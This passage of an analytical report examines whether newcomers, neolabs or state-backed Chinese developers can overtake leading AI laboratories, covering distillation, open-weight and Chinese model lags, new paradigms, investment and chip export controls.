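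Distillation has other limits. Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere, and OpenAI's mini models are often weaker at recalling facts. Strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower has to set up and fund on its own.

By a rough calculation, distillation could cut a poor laboratory's lag behind the leaders from ten months to four. The calculation assumes that distillation makes the laboratory four times as efficient relative to the leaders, which effectively turns a tenfold shortage of computing power into a 2.5-fold one. It also assumes that software efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimated, and that each laboratory's computing power grows fourfold a year, like Anthropic's spending on it. Effective computing power then grows sixteenfold a year,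 enough to make up a tenfold shortage in ten months and a 2.5-fold one in four. Epoch has measured a lag close to four months, but the inputs are too rough for the match to mean much.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Many of the followers publish their models' weights, which makes their lag relatively easy to track. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. The average for early 2026 was four months.

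Epoch AI's method for the 2026 figure favors followers. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the leading model wasn't clearly better. It re-estimates the scores many times to allow for uncertainty and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the estimates. If the open model's central score had to be higher than the leading model's, the 2026 lag would be six months.

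The later figures come from narrower tests. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared hacking abilities in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds results on hacking and on furniture assembly, which tests visual and spatial reasoning.

| Published | Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
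| July 2026 | AISI's cybersecurity tests | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch's cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |

The tests in the table are too different to show a trend, though the results may look like a steady slide. On its own tests, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from an earlier range of six to ten months. A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

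Epoch AI notes that the true lag is probably longer than the averages on the capabilities index, because public tests tend to overstate the abilities of open models and leading companies hold some models back.

All these figures are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the closed frontier was at the level of today's best open model. A forward-looking measure counts the months until an open model matches today's best closed one. R1 reached some of o1-preview's scores about 4.3 months after o1-preview came out. A backward-looking series records that lag in January 2025, when R1 arrived, and a forward-looking one records it in September 2024, when o1-preview did.

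The forward-looking figure is usually more useful for planning, but nobody knows it until the follower catches up. Averaging past catch-ups can understate it, because the average leaves out those still under way. Suppose an open model takes three months to match a closed model released in January, while another closed model, released in March, is still unmatched in December. The average is three months, though the second lag has already reached nine. If lags are growing, the latest backward-looking figure will also be too low as a forecast.

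A steady lag is good evidence that followers are keeping up, but not that they will ever lead. In the fast-follower example, the rival copies successfully every time but still comes second. A laboratory that did all its own research at the leader's pace, starting a few months later, would have the same steady lag. If the leader stopped releasing its models, only the rival that depended on them would slow down.

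### Leads that expire and leads that renew themselves

Abiri (2025), a law professor, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries should not drop safety rules to win an AI race, because they cannot assume that a lead will last. If the lead disappears within months, a country has accepted lasting risks for a brief advantage.

The main evidence that rivals can catch up is how quickly Chinese models improved. In Arena's user votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

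Abiri attributes the convergence mostly to falling costs, open publication and researchers changing jobs. The price of using a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens. About 66% of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) released in 2023 were open, up from 44% a year earlier. Technology also spreads without its developer's permission. In 2023, Meta's first Llama model leaked and a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology.

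This is strong evidence that other developers soon reproduce any particular capability, but weaker evidence that they will overtake the leader. Falling costs help leaders too, which is why Epoch AI asks whether a gain favours the poorer laboratory. When two models score close to the maximum on MMLU, a difference of 0.3 points is little indication of which is better at harder work. The Arena comparison also ends a month after R1 came out, when Chinese developers were unusually close. Epoch AI found that, over the longer period since 2023, Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four, and that every model at the frontier had come from the United States.

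Abiri and Epoch therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both describe advantages that last for months, but a leader that keeps producing new ones can stay ahead for years even as each one expires. Abiri's point matters more to a government hoping to keep a dangerous capability out of other countries' hands, while Epoch's matters more for predicting who will be ahead when AI research is automated.

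Epoch's doubts apply mainly to laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and some followers have much more than that. Meta and SpaceXAI can hire from the leaders, study their products and afford very large training runs, but in August 2026 they were about as far behind the leaders as DeepSeek was.

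## Could a new paradigm put a newcomer in front?

A company that copies the leaders usually stays behind them, so an entrant that wants first place probably needs something the leaders don't have, most obviously a new paradigm that works better than today's language models. Investors have put about $18 billion into six neolabs, three of which are looking for such a paradigm.

For a newcomer to take the lead this way, four things have to be true:

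1. The present paradigm stalls, or something better beats it.
2. An outsider finds the better method.
3. The incumbents can't adopt it quickly.
4. All this happens before the incumbents automate AI research.

Each of these could happen, but even if each is fairly plausible, the combination is unlikely, especially if the incumbents automate AI research within a year or two.

### Whether language models are running out

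Ilya Sutskever helped start the deep learning boom in 2012 and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he sees 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 as another age of research. The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI* adds that he expects larger models to keep improving, but thinks the next breakthroughs depend on new ways of learning. So he is betting that something will overtake language models, and because they could keep improving until that happens, the bet is hard to check in advance.

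Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, favours a different replacement, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue that scaling is not enough, pointing to persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning, which means working through explicit rules. In May 2026 Marcus (2026) wrote that AI laboratories were now combining the two approaches by surrounding their models with conventional software tools, and called the trend "absolute vindication". If he is right, this is bad news for newcomers, because the laboratories added a rival idea to their language models and nobody used it to overtake them.

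*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes the most developed argument that a stall would help newcomers. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reportedly been disappointed by their latest big pretraining runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of text. One estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, of which leading models were using about 15 trillion.

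Caputo asks what would happen if pretraining had a ceiling and nothing else raised general ability much. The leaders would slow down at the ceiling, and other companies would catch up. The leaders would also need fewer chips, so chips would become cheaper and easier to get. Researchers would see a chance to get ahead and leave to found their own companies. Giant companies would find it harder to justify putting billions into one developer, so venture investors might spread their money over many long shots. Many more companies would have a chance at the next breakthrough, though none of this puts a newcomer in front.

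Something like this seemed to be happening for a while in 2025, when DeepSeek and xAI came close to first place. By August 2026, both had fallen further behind, and the leaders had not cut back on chips.

Caputo had allowed for this outcome too. Reasoning models let a company use more computing power when a model answers a question. Developers can also use existing models to generate training data, so more chips can make up for a shortage of data. Automated research could even let companies use computing power to produce new ideas. All three favour the companies with the most chips. His argument that the frontier would spread therefore depends on a lasting stall in progress, and the one in early 2025 was brief if it happened at all. Progress has sped up since then. A newcomer can't count on the leaders slowing down, so it needs a method that beats language models while they are still improving.

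### What the six neolabs are betting on

SSI, Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs are the three neolabs with a new method in mind.

SSI has said the least about its method. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), a Chinese article about SSI's deal with the chipmaker Nvidia, reports that Sutskever thinks language models generalise poorly and can excel at a particular task but fail when the setting changes. He leans towards a learning mechanism closer to the brain's, with its own internal feedback. According to The AI Corner's summary of his interview, the goal is a system that can learn any job extremely fast, not one that already knows everything.

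In NVIDIA's July 2026 announcement, SSI described itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Sutskever added, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". Outsiders can't test that statement because SSI hasn't released any notable models or research papers (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Even the amount SSI has raised is unclear. FutureSearch's total is $8 billion, made up of Nvidia's $5 billion and about $3 billion from earlier rounds. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) treats the $5 billion as a reported figure. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites the data company PitchBook for $7 billion raised before the Nvidia deal. Adding Nvidia's $5 billion would bring that total to about $12 billion. SiliconANGLE, also citing PitchBook, says SSI has raised more than $7 billion and lists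 Nvidia among the backers, so the $7 billion may already include some of Nvidia's money.

David Silver, who founded Ineffable Intelligence, led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. FutureSearch reports that he calls human data a fossil fuel and wants to build systems that learn from their own experience. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion from investors including Google, Nvidia and a British state fund. This was Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first big funding).

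Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that nobody will reach human-level AI by building on language models. His company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, including in response to their own actions. AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026.

Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI are better described as having a new business than a new paradigm. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells a tool called Tinker for customising models. It has also released its own language model, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Inkling first ranked thirteenth of about a hundred models on Artificial Analysis's index. Reflection releases models that anyone can download. Its first, Beam 1.0, came out in October and scored 30 on the same index, when a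 model needed 54 to rank fifth.

As far as the public evidence shows, both companies are trying to beat the incumbents using the incumbents' method with far fewer chips, so a change of paradigm would hurt them too. Either company could still do well commercially.

Discovery Loop is harder to classify. Jeff Dean, previously Google's chief scientist, founded it with three colleagues in August 2026 to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people. Its agents have run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models, its infrastructure and problems it wants to solve later. He says each person is at least ten times as productive as "what we have seen elsewhere", based on "various metrics" that he doesn't name.

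This is a new way of doing research, which might lead to a new kind of model but doesn't start from one. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to do the same thing with much more computing power. In its forecast, FutureSearch saw Discovery Loop mainly as a user of other companies' frontier models. Dean's mention of agents improving "our models" suggests that the company has some of its own, though he gives no details. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that the company's commercial plans are still undefined.

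FutureSearch forecast how much computing power each neolab will have and when each will first have a frontier model, defined as one of the top five. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Company | Main bet | Computing power at the end of 2028, in gigawatts | Median date of a frontier model | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence | New method | 0.29 (0.06–1.09) | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
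| Reflection AI | New business | 0.12 (0.01–0.6) | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | New business | 0.9 (0.15–1.8) | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | New method | 0.16 (0.025–0.75) | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | Automated research | 0.21 (0.01–1.15) | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | New method | 0.028 (0.003–0.21) | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

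FutureSearch made its forecast for Discovery Loop before the company closed its seed round. The $1.2 billion is already above the low end of the $0.8 billion to $30 billion range forecast for the end of 2028, so the worst outcomes for the company now look less likely.

The late dates for Ineffable and AMI partly reflect how FutureSearch measures success. As FutureSearch notes for both companies, progress in world models or in learning from experience wouldn't show up on language model leaderboards until someone turned it into a product that could be tested the same way. A forecast of June 2039 is therefore weaker evidence against LeCun's method than it looks, but it is still a reason to doubt that AMI will compete for customers soon.

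None of this shows that an outsider, rather than an incumbent, would find a better method. The large laboratories do a lot of exploratory research themselves, and past breakthroughs have come from both groups. Researchers at the University of Toronto, including Sutskever, made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition that set off the deep learning boom. Google invented the transformer design behind language models, and OpenAI produced the first reasoning models. Incumbents have less reason to look for a replacement while their present method keeps working, which gives outsiders one advantage now.

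### How quickly incumbents could adopt it

The transformer is the best recent example of a rich company failing to exploit a breakthrough, in this case its own. Eight Google researchers published the design in June 2017. OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, released its first GPT model a year later. By 2020 it had GPT-3, which was about 1,500 times as large, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT. Google had used transformers to improve its search engine and had built a capable chatbot, but it was slow to release one to the public, partly because it worried about the errors a chatbot would make. Google's models first led the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT came out.

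So a company with plenty of money, chips and researchers can lose years. If something similar happened again and the incumbents took 28 months to respond, a newcomer would have a very good chance of taking the lead.

The rest of the story is less encouraging for neolabs. OpenAI got ahead by scaling up someone else's invention, which it could afford to do because Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. A neolab that found a better method would be the inventor, as Google was, but without Google's resources. It would also have to keep the method secret while it raised money and trained larger models. OpenAI started working with the transformer so quickly because Google had published it. SSI publishes nothing, which should help, but rivals soon matched OpenAI's first reasoning model even though OpenAI had kept its methods secret.

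In a 1986 study of airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson found that newcomers tended to introduce the changes that made existing skills obsolete, while established companies introduced most of those that built on existing skills. A method that learned without large collections of human text would make some of the leading AI developers' skills obsolete, such as knowing which data to use, but their skill at running very large training jobs would probably remain useful.

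Companies can also misjudge a change that looks small. In 1990 Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described how successive leaders in machines for printing circuits onto chips lost their positions. Engineers at one of them, Kasper Instruments, examined a rival machine from Canon and concluded it was a copy of their own. The parts were similar, but Canon had changed how they worked together, and the engineers missed the importance of that.

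A leading company's existing customers can also keep it from adopting a new technology. Clayton Christensen showed in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that established disk drive makers were very good at improvements their customers wanted, even technically difficult ones. They were much worse at switching to smaller drives, which at first held too little data for those customers and sold instead to makers of smaller computers.

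Continual learning, which means learning from experience after release, is perhaps where the AI incumbents are most likely to make the same mistake. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, gave a reason a leading laboratory might not bother with it. Each business customer would need its own copy of the model, which would learn on the job, and would have to start again whenever the laboratory released a new version. With new versions every couple of months, the feature could look like a lot of trouble for little benefit. A neolab without existing customers might be willing to build a weaker model that learned, and improve it from there.

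People also disagree about how much of their existing work the incumbents could reuse. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that further training can't turn a model trained to imitate human text into a true continual learner. Another of Alexander's readers took this to mean that developers would have to design a system for continual learning from the start. Others replied that language models already learn in ways other than imitation, and that practicality and cost probably matter more than any technical limit. If Byrnes is right, the incumbents' trained models would give them less of a head start than it seems.

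The incumbents' computers would still be a large advantage. In his 1986 work on who profits from inventions, David Teece describes how EMI, a British music and electronics company, introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Within about six years it lost the lead to companies such as General Electric, which already had the sales force and support staff to sell complicated medical machines. For AI developers, the equivalent assets are chips, data centres and customers, and most neural networks can run on the same chips. In 2025 OpenAI had over six times the computing capacity that FutureSearch expects SSI to have at the end of 2028. If OpenAI reached ten gigawatts, SSI's method would have to be 34 times as efficient to match it, and SSI would stay level only until OpenAI adopted the method.

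SSI is also getting more chips. 智东西 reports that the Nvidia deal should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within 12 months. If SSI showed investors or customers something clearly better than a language model, it could probably raise far more than FutureSearch assumes in its median forecast. It would then have to build or rent data centres faster than the incumbents could work out what it had done. The incumbents would need only the know-how, which usually spreads faster than data centres can be built.

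An incumbent can also buy a newcomer or invest in one. Within months of the Toronto researchers' 2012 result, Google bought the company they had set up. It is now an investor in at least three of the six neolabs. SiliconANGLE lists its parent Alphabet among SSI's backers, and Google invested in Ineffable. Small (2026), in *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company*, reports that Google is taking a stake in Discovery Loop and supplying cloud computing for its first year. A minority stake would give Google a share of the profits if one of these companies overtook it, and might make it easier for Google to offer to buy the company, but it doesn't entitle Google to the company's secrets.

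### Whether it could happen in time

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander responds to people who say that AGI must be a long way off because it needs a new paradigm. Most of his argument is also relevant to market leadership, though that isn't his subject.

He first asks how different the new paradigm would have to be. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Sceptics such as LeCun usually say the field went wrong later, with language models. Replacing language models would be a change about as big as the transformer, which was nine years old when he wrote. Replacing deep learning itself would be a bigger change, comparable to one from sixteen years earlier.

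To estimate when such a change might come, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its simplest mathematical form, if the last change of that size came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

chance = t / (a + t)

For a change as big as the transformer, *a* is 9, which gives a 25% chance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For one as big as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should put a 25% chance on someone developing one within three to five years.

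Alexander's readers mainly objected that he was making a statistical argument from a single data point. He had defended the rule a little earlier, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, as the best default for someone who knows nothing else about a process. But people do know other things about AI. One reader observed that the time between big advances has been getting shorter, which would bring the next one nearer. Alexander agrees that growth in the number of researchers, and help from AI, should make advances come faster than the rule suggests.

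There is also a case for later dates. Byrnes expects a far more powerful method that nobody has discovered yet, and in *Foom & Doom 1* gives "probably 5–25 years" until AGI. A commenter replied that the success of language models is the only reason anyone has very short timelines. Someone who thinks these models will fall short has no strong reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding one. The rule is probably best used to compare dates, with little weight on the exact percentages.

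The table uses it to estimate the chance that a new paradigm arrives before the incumbents automate AI research, for the same three dates as earlier. The last column is illustrative. It multiplies the estimate for a transformer-sized change by an assumed 30% chance that an outsider finds it and an assumed 25% chance that the incumbents then adopt it too slowly.

| AI research automated by the end of | Change as big as the transformer comes first | Change as big as deep learning comes first | A newcomer takes the lead this way |
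| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 2035 | 50% | 36% | 3.8% |
| 2045 | 68% | 54% | 5.1% |

If an outsider were twice as likely to find the method, and the incumbents twice as likely to be slow, the last column would read 3%, 15% and 20%. The date matters a lot under either set of assumptions, mostly because so little can happen by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is generous, because it covers only the discovery and not the time needed to train a large model.

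Alexander's most discouraging point for newcomers concerns computing power. He notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but says that companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to repeat. Any frontier laboratory willing to bet on a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power, whereas a neolab would still have to scale up. He also expects that if language models stopped improving, the leading laboratories would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and then carry on.

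One of his readers agreed that the laboratories won't put their full effort into the search for a new paradigm until scaling fails. That gives outsiders a head start of unknown length, but it helps a neolab only if its method works before scaling fails, or if the method turns out to be one that wasn't already available.

The deadline in the fourth condition may also be less strict than it sounds. In one scenario in *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current AI progress models*, language models take over their own improvement and quickly reach the method's limit, which is short of AGI. Improving a known method mostly means trying things and keeping those that raise a score, so an AI could do it without much originality. The incumbents could then automate nearly all of their present research in 2027 and still be stuck short of AGI in 2030, which would let an outsider pass them.

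If the automated researchers are also good at finding new methods, which is closer to Kokotajlo's view, the incumbents will probably reach the next paradigm first. Evidence on how well AI systems choose research directions would help decide between the two.

### Is backing a neolab a bet against superintelligence?

FutureSearch concludes that investors in neolabs don't believe in recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI. In its view, they are betting that progress in language models will level off, and therefore against superintelligence.

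The forecasts in its table don't establish this. The medians for SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines are all close to FutureSearch's own date for superhuman AI, around 2031. Each of the three has at least an even chance of having had a frontier model by January 2032. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one had succeeded by then would be at least 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). They aren't independent, since a fall in AI investment would hurt all three, but the chance can't be below 50%. Given these dates, the first neolab could easily reach the frontier before superhuman AI arrives.

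FutureSearch counts any model in the top five as being at the frontier, so a neolab could get there without threatening the leader, as several companies have done since 2024. The conclusion rests instead on the shortage of computing power and the chance that automated research keeps the ranking of developers fixed.

The conclusion is also more convincing if timelines are shorter than FutureSearch expects. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. FutureSearch gives SSI slightly more than a 10% chance of a frontier model by the end of that year, and each of the other five less than 10%. Someone who accepts both forecasts should expect all six to be too late.

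Someone who expects an incumbent to win might still have good reasons to invest in a neolab such as SSI. The simplest is a small chance of a very large gain. PitchBook valued SSI at $32 billion. If success would make the company worth $1 trillion, an investor breaks even on average with a 3.2% chance of success, or 6.4% if later funding rounds halve the investor's share. An investor could therefore be 90% sure that OpenAI or Anthropic will reach superintelligence first and still find SSI attractive. The case is stronger for someone who also owns shares in the incumbents, because the neolab pays off when the rest of the portfolio does badly.

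Early investors may not need the technology to work if they can sell at a higher price. According to 智东西, SSI was worth $5 billion in September 2024. By July 2026 its value had risen more than sixfold, though it had no product. A large company might also buy a neolab for its staff, much as Meta bought a stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive.

Suppliers have their own motives for investing. SSI had mostly used Google's chips before the Nvidia deal, and 余 describes the investment as a way to move SSI to Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia should get some of its money back through chip orders, whatever SSI discovers. Nvidia also saw SSI's confidential research before investing, which 余 takes as a sign that Nvidia found important progress there. That is possible, but Nvidia would have been easier to persuade than most investors because it had chips to sell.

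Discovery Loop is the clearest counterexample to FutureSearch's inference. It is trying to build AI that improves AI, so backing it makes most sense for someone who does believe in recursive self-improvement and thinks a small, very good team could do it well. LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton both invested, although LeCun has long dismissed the idea that language models will lead to human-level AI and Hinton has warned since 2023 that AI may soon be more intelligent than people. Their investments are therefore weak evidence of what either expects from superintelligence.

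FutureSearch's inference fits AMI much better, since LeCun says the leading method won't reach human-level AI. But an investor in AMI needs only to think he might be right. The inference fits Thinking Machines least well, because a company that sells tools for customising models could earn a good return for years while another company's model leads.

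## Could state or regional backing put a newcomer in front?

A government can pay for things that no neolab could afford, and several Chinese companies are already within a year of the frontier. One of them could plausibly take first place in the 2030s. That is much less likely by the end of 2027, because Chinese developers are mainly short of chips, and a country needs years to build its own supply. Most government programmes elsewhere have smaller budgets than the companies they would have to beat.

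### What a government can supply

Money is the fastest kind of support for a government to provide, but governments no longer have much more to offer than private investors do. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That sum would cover about seven months of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

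Governments have a clearer advantage in things companies can't buy. They can approve power lines quickly, release public data such as health records, promise contracts from ministries and armed forces, and keep foreign competitors out. Their intelligence services can also steal a rival's model. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Kind of support | Time before it helps |
| --- | --- |
| Money for an existing developer | Weeks to months |
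| Public data, government contracts or a ban on foreign rivals | Six months to two years |
| Imported chips in an existing building | Four months to a year |
| New power supplies and data centres | One to four years |
| A chip factory that uses foreign machines | Three to five years |
| An advanced chip industry that doesn't | More than ten years |

xAI filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips in about four months. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, needed about three and a half years to get from construction to volume production in Arizona, although it already knew how to make the chips. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and still depends on foreign machines for its best factories.

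States have put newcomers in front before. European governments backed Airbus from 1970, and it first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. Taiwan's government provided almost half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, and the company overtook Intel in manufacturing technology around 2018. Both took more than thirty years. A newcomer in AI should be able to take the lead faster, since developing a new generation of models takes months while a new airliner takes most of a decade, but the necessary power plants and chip factories still take years to build.

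### Leading the world or leading at home

A state can make a company the leader in its home market without improving the company's models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a Chinese developer will lead that market however far it trails them. Baidu dominated Chinese web search for years after Google left in 2010 but never came close to leading in any other country.

A protected market can still help a company reach the frontier if the company earns enough there to pay for research. So far, Chinese AI developers earn very little. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and has doubled it every year since 2022. Another doubling would bring it to $210 million, about what Anthropic was earning every 28 hours in August 2026. Investors have nonetheless bid up Z.ai's value, from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January to $65 billion in July.

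It isn't clear that Beijing is aiming for first place. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan said Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to drug discovery, and are not trying to achieve AGI. They also want China to make everything AI needs, including the chips. China could fully achieve these goals with models that trail the American ones by half a year.

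China also has no obvious champion. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, lists more than a dozen companies with their own families of models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, and thinks there may never be one that beats OpenAI or Anthropic at everything. Different companies might lead in different areas, as ByteDance has in video. Having so many developers makes China hard to knock out of the competition, but it also spreads a limited supply of chips very thinly.

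### How far behind China is

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag probably peaked in the spring of 2024, when Chinese developers were still trying to match GPT-4.

The lag varies considerably between releases, which the average doesn't show. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3 on the ECI, which American models had reached about four months earlier. The next strong Chinese models, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all scored within a point of it. Between July and December the best American score rose from about 147 to 154, and the Chinese lag grew to more than eight months.

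In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared America's "commanding lead" gone. It based this on K3 beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, and on K3 ranking above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's user votes while costing 40% less. Axios added that Chinese developers may owe some of their progress to distillation and smuggled chips, and that new American models could regain some of the lead.

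Within days, scaling01 (2026) replied with *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, which measured K3's lag as 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index but 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks included no hacking tests and no serious mathematics, and K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on Epoch's FrontierMath problems.

K3 trailed the best American models on the missing hacking tests when British and American government testers ran them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did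 so on about 20 of them.

| Period | Test | Lag of the Chinese model or models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023–2025 | ECI, average | 7 months |
| April 2026 | Nine benchmarks run by CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| July 2026 | ECI, preliminary, Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

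The gap has widened since the summer. Kimi K3 was about five points behind Fable 5 in Epoch's September scores, or a little over four months at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. By the time Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166, K3 was eight or nine points behind, or about seven months, though a newer Chinese model may have done better. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months.

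Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index on 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January.

Part of that increase comes from the October revision of the index, which also gave long agentic tasks more weight. But the gap was 12 points just after the revision and grew to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score rose by one. The wider gap also undermines scaling01's forecast, based on the older index, that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027. Scaling01 had little confidence in that index and found no such crossing on the ECI.

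### Chips and export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Chinese developers get around the restrictions mainly by buying smuggled chips or renting chips abroad. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the controls don't prevent because they cover sales but not remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

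These examples come from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that also cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans. The analysis found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures exclude other Chinese chipmakers, but also the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Chinese production could grow quickly and still take a long time to matter. Suppose Huawei's output is 2% of Nvidia's in 2027 and that share doubles every year. It would reach 16% in 2030 and pass Nvidia's output in 2033. Sustaining that pace would be very hard, since Nvidia is growing too. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and China has no access to them. China also can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

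Chinese chips are good enough to train a competitive model, though. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on them, according to Gul, and within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But use on OpenRouter reflects price more than capability, and a single training run is much less demanding than the thousands of experiments behind a frontier model. The different kinds of Chinese chips also use incompatible software, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

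In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap between the countries was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years. Its reasons were the export controls, the difficulty of expanding chip production, and the enormous data centres that American companies were about to finish. Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, had said the gap might be widening.

Epoch is much less sure about what happens after two or three years. Chinese chipmakers will have had more time to catch up, and Washington may change its export rules, as it did in December 2025 when President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. China might also decide to pursue AGI in earnest, and Epoch sees signs of that in the latest Five-Year Plan. Automated research, however, could widen the capability gap even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

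### Two scenarios for 2028, and the view that China has caught up

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios for competition between the United States and China that year. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and China doesn't match a breakthrough that an American company releases in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

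In the second scenario, Washington has done little or has loosened the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap data centres and models to much of the world.

Anthropic warns in its introduction that Chinese companies could overtake America, but even in its bad scenario they remain slightly behind, so no Chinese developer has the best model. The scenario is about influence and military power, for which a close second may be enough.

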